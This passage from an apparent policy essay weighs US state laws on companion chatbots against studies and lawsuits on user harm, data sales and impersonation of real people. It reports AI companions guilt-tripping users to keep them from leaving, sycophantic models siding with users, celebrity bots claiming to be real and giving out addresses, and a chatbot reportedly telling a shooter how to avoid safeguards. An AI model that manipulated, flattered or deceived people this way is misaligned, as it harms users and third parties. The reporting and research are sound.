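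An executive order can't repeal a state statute. According to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, the order instead created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, on the grounds that they interfere with interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment. It also threatened to withhold federal funding from states with onerous AI rules. New York, California and the other states passed their 2026 laws despite the order.

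The order also called for a federal bill to pre-empt state AI laws, except those on child safety. If Congress followed that plan, most of the relationship rules would probably survive, because legislators wrote them for minors. Article 47's notices to adults would be more likely to be pre-empted. Whether Article 48 falls under the exception could be disputed, because it protects children by restricting what a chatbot may say to any adult who has not proved their age.

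## Does harm to users justify restricting companion AI?

Most of the state laws that Congress might override rest on the idea that companion AI harms the people who use it. Supporters of these laws make at least four claims: that chatbots worsen users' mental-health crises, make users dependent, manipulate them for profit, and expose what they have confided. A law that deals with one of these problems may do nothing about the others. The evidence for some of these claims is also much better than for others.

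### People in crisis

The evidence that chatbots worsen crises comes mostly from individual deaths. Besides those of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, Fraser and colleagues cite the case of a Belgian father who died after a chatbot on the app Chai reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Chat logs from such cases can show what the software wrote but not what would have happened without it, because people may turn to a chatbot precisely because they are already in danger.

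OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 1.2 million people, have a conversation in a given week that shows signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't measure how often ChatGPT makes such thoughts worse, and some users report that a chatbot helped. *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief (Bernstein, 2026), cites a study of students who used Replika, 3% of whom said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These reports have the same weakness as the evidence from deaths, because nobody knows how the students would have fared without the app.

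Randomised trials are the usual way to separate cause from coincidence, but they are too small to detect very rare harms. If a trial followed 2,000 users and none of them died, the true death rate could still be as high as 1 in 670. For an app with 20 million users, that rate would mean about 30,000 deaths.

One can argue for a crisis protocol without proving that chatbots cause suicides. When a user writes about suicide, the software will send some reply, and a bad one could be fatal. A rule about those replies has little effect on other users, apart from the monitoring it requires.

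### Comfort and dependence

Experiments support users' claims that a companion makes them feel less lonely, at least for a while. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues ran several for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). In one, people who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes reported a drop in loneliness of about 7 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the same as people who talked to a human stranger. Watching YouTube had no significant effect.

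In another experiment, 314 people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness fell by an average of 6 points during each session, a small effect (0.20 standard deviations). But loneliness also declined over the week among 362 people who only filled in a daily questionnaire, so there is little sign that the relief from each session built up.

Texting with another person may relieve loneliness better than texting with a chatbot. Fortune (2026) reports on a study of first-year college students in which daily texting with a chatbot built to be an "ideal friend" did not reduce loneliness, while texting with a randomly chosen student did. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

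Interviews reveal benefits that a loneliness scale would not measure. Most of the young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) thought their AI romances had been good for them. One woman took her medication more regularly because her companion nudged her. Another participant said his companion had helped him manage stress so well that he stopped his medication and therapy. Stopping was a benefit only if he no longer needed them, which an interview can't establish.

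The best-known evidence on dependence comes from a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. People who spent more time with it ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it. The regression coefficients for daily time were small, at 0.03 on a 1-to-4 scale for loneliness and 0.10 on a 1-to-5 scale for dependence. The researchers did not control how long people talked beyond the minimum, so lonely people may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

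The researchers did randomly assign the type of chatbot and the topic, and those results fit the usual worries less well. People given personal topics became slightly lonelier than people who chose their own, but less dependent. An emotionally expressive voice led to less dependence than plain text. But that comparison adjusts for time spent, and people with the expressive voice spent longer with the chatbot (6.2 minutes a day against 4.4), so the adjustment may hide part of the voice's effect.

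A later experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied a chatbot's warmth directly by altering the internal workings of an open model. Its five versions ranged from cold and formal to openly eager for a relationship. The warmer versions simulated emotions, claimed to have lived experiences and showed a personal interest in the user, which is much of what the new relationship rules forbid. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

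The warmer versions increased sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100 compared with the colder ones, and increased the wish for future AI companionship by nearly as much. They had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. About 23% of all participants showed a pattern the researchers associate with dependency, in which people like the AI less over time but find it harder to part from. The warmer versions produced one extra case for every 23 users, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics. The pattern is a statistical category, not a diagnosis, and participants used the AI for only a few minutes a day, far less than devoted users do.

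In the trial, moderately warm versions of the chatbot created the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off. A rule aimed only at extravagant declarations would therefore miss the design that most encourages attachment. Letting the chatbot draw on earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. California and New York limit chatbots' memory for minors. Privacy may justify those limits, but this trial gives little reason to expect them to prevent attachment.

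In *Living with AI Companions*, a longer study without random assignment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing. The estimated effect on wellbeing through reduced human contact was only about 0.02 standard deviations. The second survey measured chatbot use, human contact and wellbeing at the same time, so the same pattern would appear if people had lost friends first and then turned to chatbots.

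*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another year-long study. Adults who felt lonely were more likely to seek a chatbot's company, and doing so may have made them lonelier later.

The evidence that warm chatbots create attachment is much stronger than the evidence that attachment makes the average adult worse off. Some people may still benefit and others suffer without the average showing it, and no trial has lasted as long as the relationships that worry parents and legislators.

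### Goodbyes and flattery

Many companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so they benefit when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what six popular apps do when a user says goodbye. Five replied manipulatively in 37% of cases, for instance by making the user feel guilty. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to promote wellbeing, never did.

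The users in the audit were simulated, although the abstract refers to "real farewells". GPT-4o wrote a few messages to each chatbot, and the researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. The audit therefore measures how the apps responded to simulated new users. It can't show whether a company designed the replies or its model learned them from romantic fiction.

The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person randomly received one of six replies and could leave at any time.

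| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| It needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| The user hasn't answered it yet | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| It grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

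Curiosity explained the effect of the last reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the others. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75% of users repeated that they wanted to leave.

The time lost was short, and the experiment does not show that anyone came to harm. In another experiment, manipulative replies made people more likely to say they would abandon the app, especially when the chatbot was needy or coercive. The risk of losing users may therefore deter companies from the crudest tactics. It is less likely to deter them from arousing curiosity with the promise of one more thing, which kept people longest and annoyed few of them. Curiosity is not on Washington's list of manipulative techniques, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the general wording or the ban on discouraging breaks.

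Flattery may do more lasting damage because it can affect how users treat other people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models approved of what users had done 49% more often. When members of an online forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

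In their most realistic experiment, researchers had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a more candid chatbot. After eight exchanges, people in the flattering group rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Across the experiments, participants also trusted the flattering chatbots more and were keener to use them again. The researchers measured intentions after a single conversation, not whether the quarrels lasted longer. They also tested general advice rather than companionship, but a companion that hears only one side of every quarrel has many more chances to have this effect.

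In July 2026, a California Assembly committee cited these findings in its analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law. The findings support the bill's limits on praise. They are also a reason to protect adults, since all the participants were adults.

### Intimate data and the sale of Character.AI

People tell chatbots a great deal. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated their comfort sharing personal information with the AI at 68 out of 100 on average, even though some got the coldest version. Other signs of attachment averaged between 42 and 50. People assigned to emotional topics became more comfortable sharing than those who discussed politics, and the gap more than doubled over the month. These results measure willingness to confide rather than harm, which comes when somebody else gets the information.

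Character.AI's bankruptcy showed one way this can happen. When the company filed in October 2026, its users' conversations became an asset it could sell to pay its creditors. State attorneys general objected, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). Under US bankruptcy law, a company that has promised not to pass on personal data generally can't break that promise in a bankruptcy sale unless the judge approves, after an independent privacy ombudsman has had a chance to advise. But this protection doesn't apply if the company's privacy policy reserves the right to transfer data along with the business, as many do.

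Character.AI announced in December 2026 that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*). The sale still needs court approval. The company says adults' data will go to the buyer, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not.

It is hard to see why adults should get so much less protection. Users may have told a character about a marriage, an illness or a crime under one company's rules, and they did not choose the next owner. A law that required the buyer to get each user's permission or delete the chats would not stop anyone from talking to a chatbot. Of the four claims about user harm, this one requires the least psychological evidence and is the least paternalistic.

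### Does it help to say that the chatbot is a machine?

All twelve states with companion-chatbot laws require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI. Disclosure protects users who mistake the chatbot for a person, but Fraser and colleagues note that most users already know it is AI and become attached anyway.

The experiments support the same conclusion. In the 15-minute study of loneliness, participants who believed their chatbot was a person had only a slightly larger drop in loneliness, relative to the spread of scores, than those who knew the truth, though only 32 people were deceived. Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people the same kind of advice, telling some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. This made no significant difference to how flattery affected their judgement or their willingness to make amends.

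A disclosure can also correct a mistake that users aren't making. Participants in the British trial knew they were talking to AI, yet a month with the warmer versions raised their belief that AI can be conscious or have feelings by 5 points out of 100. A notice that the companion is "not human" doesn't address that belief. A North Carolina bill addressed it more directly by requiring a statement that chatbots cannot feel emotions such as love or lust.

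None of these experiments tested New York's three-hourly reminders. In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued that such reminders could do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they worry most about isolated people, who may be distressed to hear again that their only confidant is not real. They also fear that some users might want to join the chatbot in its own reality, a wish one young person expressed in a final message before dying by suicide. WUWM, a Milwaukee radio station, reports another concern, that people may confide more once reminded that no human is listening, although the law does not protect these conversations as it does those with a doctor or lawyer.

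The paper presents an argument rather than experimental results, and the authors accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts. But supporters of repeated reminders have no better evidence. A clear notice at the start is easy to defend as a matter of honesty. A state that wants to use reminders to weaken attachment should first test whether they do, especially among lonely users.

### What a doll cannot do

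Sex dolls and companion chatbots might both make their users more isolated, but a chatbot can also reply when a user mentions suicide and urge him to stay when he tries to end a conversation. Its operator can see which replies keep people talking and change the product for everyone overnight, while a doll's maker doesn't know how often the owner uses it.

This makes the argument from user harm much stronger for chatbots than for dolls. Someone buying a doll can inspect a finished object and decide whether to accept the risks, but a chatbot subscriber deals with a company that keeps influencing him after the purchase, often using information he has supplied. He can't meaningfully agree in advance to whatever the company may later learn to do with that information.

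The same control lets the company prevent harm, for instance by stopping needy replies with a single update. It also makes withdrawing a companion risky. In the British trial, sadness at parting rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. A law that forced an operator to switch off its companions suddenly could distress the users it was meant to protect.

Someone who runs a companion AI on their own computer avoids most of the risks that come from a company, since nobody else reads the chats or adjusts the software to increase sales. The software can still flatter its user or respond badly in a crisis, and no operator would notice.

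### Four proposals

Columbia law professor Clare Huntington argues in *AI Companions and Family Law* that relationships are partly a public concern, and that the state's reasons for supporting good human relationships and intervening in abusive ones also apply to relationships with chatbots. The user's attachment and the vulnerability that comes with it are real, even though the chatbot does not love the user back. Huntington would therefore have the law correct the imbalance of power between users and technology companies, and would also draw on the rules that require human therapists to have a licence.

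Family law generally lets adults choose unsuitable partners, and concentrates on abuse and on what happens when a relationship ends. By analogy, it supports rules on coercive goodbyes and abrupt shutdowns more than a ban on AI romance. New York wrote the strictest rules for minors, but Huntington also notes that the state's Office for the Aging gives free AI companions to older people, in a programme that began with 900 devices.

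The open-ended duty of care that Fraser and colleagues want could cover tactics that a list misses, such as the "one more thing" reply. But ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, warns in *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* that companies facing a vague duty will protect themselves by restricting everyone. It was discussing a "duty of loyalty" in the North Carolina bill, but the objection applies to a duty of care too. If a warm chatbot increases attachment without changing wellbeing, a company can't easily tell whether making it warmer would be careless. A general duty works better against a company that ignored a danger its own research had found.

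Bernstein proposes regulating AI companions more like drugs and medical devices. Companies would have to prove a new product safe before selling it, and a regulator could recall products already on the market. She argues that competition keeps any one company from making its companion less addictive, because it would lose users to rivals. She sees proposed bans on companions for children as recalls, because companies could return to the market with a safer design.

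The British trial shows that companies could test a companion for a month before release. But drug approval also requires evidence that the product works, and many companions might fail that requirement, as most entertainment would. A month-long trial would also miss rare crises, so the power to recall a companion matters more than the power to approve it. Recalls are unusually easy for hosted software because the operator can withdraw a faulty version from everyone at once. But a ban that is called a recall still takes companions away from 16-year-olds until a company meets the standard, and does so permanently if no company can.

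ITIF opposes bans for minors because minors would lose tutoring, support at any hour and a private place to try out parts of their personality, and because many could evade a ban with a VPN or a parent's details. It accepts disclosure rules, limits on gambling-like rewards and professional oversight of mental-health chatbots. These positions are moderate, but disclosure has the least support from the experiments.

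### Lawsuits instead of statutes

Courts could deal with some of these harms without any new law. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging among other things that ChatGPT was a defective product and that the company had failed to warn users. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

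If that number is right, ChatGPT repeatedly made the referrals that are the main requirement of New York's crisis rule, and Adam still died. A jury might treat the referrals as proof of care, or it might equally conclude that the company's system had detected the danger 100 times and continued the conversation.

In a lawsuit, a court can examine such details, whereas a statute has to set a rule for every conversation. The court can also award a family compensation and force a company to hand over internal documents. But a lawsuit usually begins after the injury, the family has to prove what caused a suicide, and a settlement may leave other companies without a clear rule.

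The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 have an easier task in one respect, because consumer-protection law lets them challenge the company's general conduct towards its customers without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Their allegation that OpenAI made the product too agreeable, so that people would trust it and use it more, closely matches what Cheng and colleagues found. But OpenAI can answer that ten other models behaved in much the same way, that customers liked this behaviour, and that being a little less willing to apologise is not much of an injury. The company's own records could be more informative than any published experiment, because it can compare versions of ChatGPT across millions of users over many months. If the suit makes such comparisons public, legislators will have far better evidence than they had when they wrote their laws.

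### Adults and minors

The trials described here all recruited adults, with an average age of around 40 in several of them, but most of the relationship rules protect only minors. Similar trials on minors would be hard to justify ethically, because researchers would have to assign children as young as 14 to a manipulative companion.

The argument for protecting minors therefore rests on a few terrible cases and on what psychologists know about adolescence. Bernstein points out that the parts of the brain that respond to social rewards develop before those that control impulses. She adds that teenagers learn from disagreement and embarrassment with their peers, which they don't experience with a companion that always agrees with them. This reasoning from general knowledge isn't proof, but it is enough to justify limits on simulated romance, guilt-tripping and flattery, since those limits take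 little of value from teenagers and the law already restricts young people's choices on similar grounds. A complete ban needs stronger evidence, because it would also take away help that some isolated teenagers may not find elsewhere.

For adults, the evidence is too weak to support a ban on AI romance. A ban would be hard paternalism, and the trials found no average loss of wellbeing large enough to justify overriding an informed choice. A rule against manipulative replies to a user's goodbye is different because it enforces the user's own decision to leave. It would barely restrict adults who enjoy a clingy or possessive character, since they could switch that behaviour on themselves. Current law gives adults very little of this protection. In New York, for example, neither chatbot statute prohibits companions from sending messages that beg a user to stay once she has proved that she is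 over 18.

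## Can companion AI harm people who never use it?

An adult can decide that a clingy AI companion is worth the risk to himself, but he can't accept a risk on someone else's behalf. Harm to third parties therefore satisfies Mill's harm principle more easily than harm to users does, if it actually happens. Companion AI could cause such harm in four ways: a developer may build the software from records of real people, a character may imitate someone who never agreed to it, a user may become more dangerous to others, or a user may give a chatbot time and affection that would have gone to family.

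### Real people in the data

A wholly invented character has no victim like the one in *Ferber*, where the film recorded a child's abuse. But the training data can involve real victims. A developer who trains an image generator on pictures of real abuse uses records whose circulation harms the children in them. The connection to a victim is closer when someone retrains a generator on photographs of one child to produce new pictures of that child. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, reported in 2023 that offenders were doing this with pictures of known victims.

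US law treats a recognisable child differently from an invented one. The federal ban on child pornography covers a picture created or altered so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in sexual conduct, and prosecutors don't have to prove that it is obscene. The Supreme Court left this rule in place when it struck down the ban on virtual images in 2002, noting that altered pictures "implicate the interests of real children".

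Text is usually different, because a language model is trained on the writing of millions of people and nobody can normally trace a companion's words of comfort to any one of them. A person whose forum posts were in the data may have a copyright or privacy complaint, but the chatbot's affectionate messages don't expose or portray her. That changes if the model repeats her private messages or someone builds a character from them.

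A more immediate problem is that users disclose information about other people. A man who confides in a companion every night will probably mention his wife's illness and his daughter's trouble at school, though neither of them accepted the operator's privacy policy. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) describes the 2024 theft of a large database of conversations, many of them sexually explicit, from the companion site Muah.ai. It also reports that Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in May 2025 for breaking EU data protection law. The Italian decision concerned Replika's users, but the same law protects any identifiable person whose data a company holds. In practice, the wife and daughter can hardly ask a company to delete data they don't know it has.

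### Companions modelled on someone else

Jennifer Ann Crecente was an 18-year-old high school student in Austin, Texas, when her former boyfriend murdered her in 2006. In October 2024, her father, Drew, received a Google alert about a new Character.AI persona. According to NDTV, it had her full name, her yearbook photograph and an invented biography describing her as a video-game journalist. Loh reports in *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* that Drew had never agreed to this.

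A user, not the company, had made the character. The Daily Dot reports that it received only 69 inquiries before its removal, while popular characters on the site had more than 20 million. In a letter to Character.AI, Drew Crecente objected to the commercial use of his daughter and said that the persona inflicted emotional distress on her family. The small audience hardly affects that complaint, because he was hurt that the character existed and that strangers could talk to it. Similarly, Sewell Setzer's mother found AI versions of him on the site while she was suing Character.AI over his death (Nolan, 2025, *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide*).

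Celebrities face the same thing on a much larger scale. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of celebrity chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three, and people had interacted with her various chatbots more than 10 million times. The celebrity chatbots often insisted they were the real person and made sexual advances. On request, some produced lifelike pictures of the women in lingerie, and one based on a 16-year-old actor produced a shirtless picture of him.

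Meta said its tools should not have made these pictures. It said the characters themselves were acceptable if they were labeled as parody, but Reuters found some without a label. Meta deleted about a dozen of the characters shortly before Reuters published its report.

Chatbots that imitate real people can also put those people in physical danger. One of the Swift characters invited a tester to the singer's home in Nashville, and the head of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA warned that stars already have trouble with stalkers. Some users act on such invitations. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems after a stroke, set out for New York to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot. Browning writes that it had repeatedly assured him it was real and had given him an address. He fell on the way and died of his injuries. If a chatbot sends someone to an occupied address,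 the residents become involved even if they have never used the app.

### Which laws protect the person who was copied?

The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their identity. In the US it is state law, and California's version covers a person's name, voice and likeness. There is an exception for work that turns the likeness into something new. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that Meta's characters did not seem to qualify for the exception because they simply used the stars' images.

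The right of publicity protects Taylor Swift much better than Jennifer Crecente, a murdered schoolgirl. Texas extends the right to dead people only if their name or likeness has commercial value, and Jennifer's probably has none. The law treats the injury mainly as lost income, but her father did not complain about lost income. If a user made the character, the operator may also invoke Section 230, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether it blocks publicity claims under state law.

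Defamation requires a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation and reaches at least one other person. A companion that used a real teacher's name and confessed to an affair with a pupil might meet this definition, but the reader has to take the statement as fact. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, partly because the journalist who read the claim did not believe it. A user who has set up a fictional scene is even less likely to believe what the character says. Defamation law would not have helped the Crecentes, since neither US nor English law lets a family sue for defamation of the dead.

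The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent, including a computer-made one that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real photograph. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the picture shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request.

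The act fits companion AI imperfectly. It requires nudity or sexual conduct, so most of the lingerie pictures probably fall outside it. A picture seen only by the user who requested it may not count as published, and the removal duty applies mainly to sites that host users' content for the public. English law is stricter. Its definition of an intimate image includes people in underwear, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create it.

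| Law | Lifelike sexual picture of a real adult | Text-only character with a real adult's name |
|---|---|---|
| Right of publicity (US states) | Possible claim if the use is commercial | Possible claim against an operator that profits from the name; unlikely against a private user |
| Defamation | Possible claim if viewers think it is real | Possible claim if a reader believes a false and damaging statement |
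| TAKE IT DOWN Act | A crime to publish if explicit | Not covered |
| English intimate-image offences | A crime to create, request or share | Not covered |

Text-only imitation is where protection is weakest. Suppose a man uploads his former girlfriend's old messages to a companion app, and the resulting character writes just as she did and tells him every night that she wants him back. There is no picture, nobody else reads the conversation and he isn't selling anything. In the United States she would probably have no remedy until he contacted or followed her, when the law on stalking could apply. (The law firm Edelson PC (2026), which represents many of the people suing AI companies, says it has filed the first lawsuit over AI-facilitated stalking.)

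Newer proposals leave most of this gap open. The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would protect people against realistic copies of their voice or face, but not against copies of how they write. New York's Article 48 will forbid chatbots from suggesting to minors that they are living individuals. That rule covers text, but it protects the user, and the person the chatbot impersonates can't enforce it.

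### Jaswant Chail and "Sarai"

The best-documented case involving a companion AI and a violent user is *R v Chail* (2023). Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act 1842. The judge heard psychiatric evidence over six days, and *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) set out what the chatbot told Chail and when.

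Chail had formed his plan in early 2021, mainly as revenge for the massacre of Indians by British troops at Amritsar in 1919. He tried to join the armed forces to get closer to the royal family, and he bought the crossbow on 9 November. He joined Replika and created a companion called Sarai on 2 December, so the chatbot did not give him the idea or prompt him to buy the crossbow.

Over the next three weeks, some of Sarai's messages encouraged his plan and others discouraged it. He told Sarai that he was an assassin, and when he asked whether it thought he was mad or delusional, it said no. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that he could. But when he said he would probably die, it replied that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it said it would never let him die, but also agreed that they would be united in death.

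The psychiatrists disagreed about his diagnosis but largely agreed about the chatbot's role. Dr Brown, who treated him, thought a lonely and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement he appeared to have received. Professor Blackwood, the prosecution's expert, thought the chatbot may have reinforced his intentions.

The judge, Hilliard, found that by Christmas Chail had become psychotic and believed he was talking to an angel through the app, but that the idea of killing the Queen came before the illness. Hilliard did not find that Replika had caused the crime, and he accepted that Chail gave up his plan after remembering that Sarai had said his purpose was to live. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, to begin in a secure hospital.

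The companion seems to have strengthened the man's resolve beforehand and then helped him abandon the attack at the last moment, so it is misleading to cite the case simply as one in which a chatbot encouraged an assassin. A crisis protocol that covered threats against others might have done better, but New York's Article 47 does not require one.

### Allegations about later attacks

Since then, plaintiffs have alleged that chatbots contributed to several killings. None of these lawsuits appears to have led to a finding that a chatbot caused an attack, and most concern ChatGPT rather than a dedicated companion app.

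An earlier suit did involve a companion. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024) reports that a 17-year-old in Texas complained to a Character.AI chatbot about limits on his screen time, and that the chatbot allegedly expressed sympathy with children who murder their parents.

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's estate filed a separate federal suit blaming his suicide on his "relationship" with ChatGPT. OpenAI asked the federal judge to pause or dismiss that case because of the similar one in state court, but the judge refused in April 2026 (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

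That ruling was procedural, but its reasoning matters for third-party harm. The judge pointed out that a chatbot's encouragement of delusions might cause a suicide but not a killing. A company might know about one of these risks and not the other. Evidence that a product endangers its users does not by itself prove that the company should have foreseen danger to their relatives.

The largest group of suits concerns killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at a school, and then herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for gun violence eight months earlier. The company closed the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators thought the threat credible and wanted to alert the police, but that the company's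 public relations side overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

The content of the conversations is also in dispute. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had told the Tumbler Ridge shooter how to avoid OpenAI's safeguards and how to 3D-print a gun. OpenAI says it refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because ChatGPT may have refused some requests and answered others. The public may soon be able to judge, since a federal judge ordered the release of the records with most redactions removed in early December (The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*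 (2026)).

Other plaintiffs say that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a plan to murder him.

### What a series of cases can prove

These cases cannot show that chatbots make people violent, because nobody knows how many of these people would have attacked someone anyway. Suppose ChatGPT has 800 million users and no effect on violence. If one user in 100,000 killed someone in a given year, 8,000 killers would have ChatGPT accounts. Some of them would have discussed their plans with it, and lawyers and journalists would find those conversations.

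To detect an effect, researchers would have to compare rates of violence between users and similar non-users, or between users of different versions of a chatbot. They would also have to count attacks that a chatbot prevented, which rarely leave a trace. Chail's change of mind is on record only because he had already reached the castle. The evidence on childlike dolls has much the same weakness.

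A court can decide a single case without a base rate. If a chatbot gave an attacker instructions that he used and could not easily have found elsewhere, the conversation and the weapon may be enough to prove that the chatbot contributed to the attack. It is harder to prove that encouragement contributed, because it leaves no physical trace like the weapon.

The main claim in the Tumbler Ridge suits is that OpenAI failed to report a planned attack, which could put it at fault even if its chatbot had no influence on the attacker. The plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI had a duty to warn people who don't use its service, and that a report would probably have prevented the shooting. Since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California has imposed a similar duty on psychotherapists whose patients make a serious threat against an identifiable person. OpenAI denies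 that it has such a duty.

A therapist knows a few dozen patients, whereas an operator must look for threats among millions of strangers. Suppose 1,000 of 800 million users are planning an attack, and a detection system catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If every flag were reported, the police would receive about 800 false reports for each true one, many about people writing crime novels or venting their anger. That is a strong objection to automatic reporting, but a much weaker one to a duty that begins once trained staff have read the conversation and judged the threat credible, as the plaintiffs say happened. OpenAI's stated policy is already to notify the police of an imminent and credible risk to others, so a legal duty would mainly let someone outside the company check how it applies that standard.

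### Partners and families

Companion AI might also harm the people around a user in nonviolent ways. A husband who talks to a companion all evening has less time for his wife, and a teenager who gets used to constant agreement may become a more difficult partner at 25. Fraser and colleagues list as a risk that companions could gradually displace human relationships, and they fear that long exposure in childhood could impair people's capacity for relationships for a generation. But they report that companions often complement human relationships, for example by supporting people through stress or bereavement.

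None of the studies described so far asked a user's partner or children what had changed for them. The survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues could not establish whether chatbots had displaced human contact. The randomised experiments on flattery by Cheng and colleagues are more informative about third parties, such as the person who doesn't get an apology from a flattered user, but they did not test romantic companions. Effects on future marriages would take a decade or more to observe.

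Courts usually compensate people for the loss of a relationship only when someone has wrongfully injured or killed their relative. The main exception was alienation of affections, a claim against a third party for damaging a marriage. North Carolina still allows such suits, but only against a "natural person", so a wife there could not sue the company behind her husband's AI companion. China's draft ban on services designed to replace social contact came closer to recognising a loss spread across many people.

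The law has good reason for this reluctance, because a wife has no legal right to her husband's evenings. Losing them, however he spends them, does not wrong her in the way that Feinberg's definition of harm requires. A child does have a right to care, but neglect law already protects that right, whatever is distracting the parent. An operator is more clearly at fault if its chatbot urges a user to distrust his wife or stop seeing his friends. Washington, California and New York have rules against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance, but these protect only minors. Extending a ban on encouraging isolation to cover adult users would also help their families, without requiring the state to decide how much time a married person may spend with a chatbot.

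## Can a simulation be wrong when it harms no one?

Some people would object to a chatbot playing a woman who never refuses a sexual request, even if the man who spends his evenings with it is content and his family has lost nothing they had a right to. They think the simulation is wrong because of what it expresses, which is a claim of symbolic harm. Philosophers developed this argument mainly for sex robots, and parts of it depend on the robot having a body.

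*The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate* (Danaher, 2017) begins with a scene from the television series *Humans*. At a party, a teenage boy switches off a robot that looks like a woman and tells his friends he is going to have sex with it. A girl asks whether they would do the same to a real woman they had knocked out, and they give up the plan. The robot feels nothing, so her objection must be about something other than its suffering.

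### The argument in four steps

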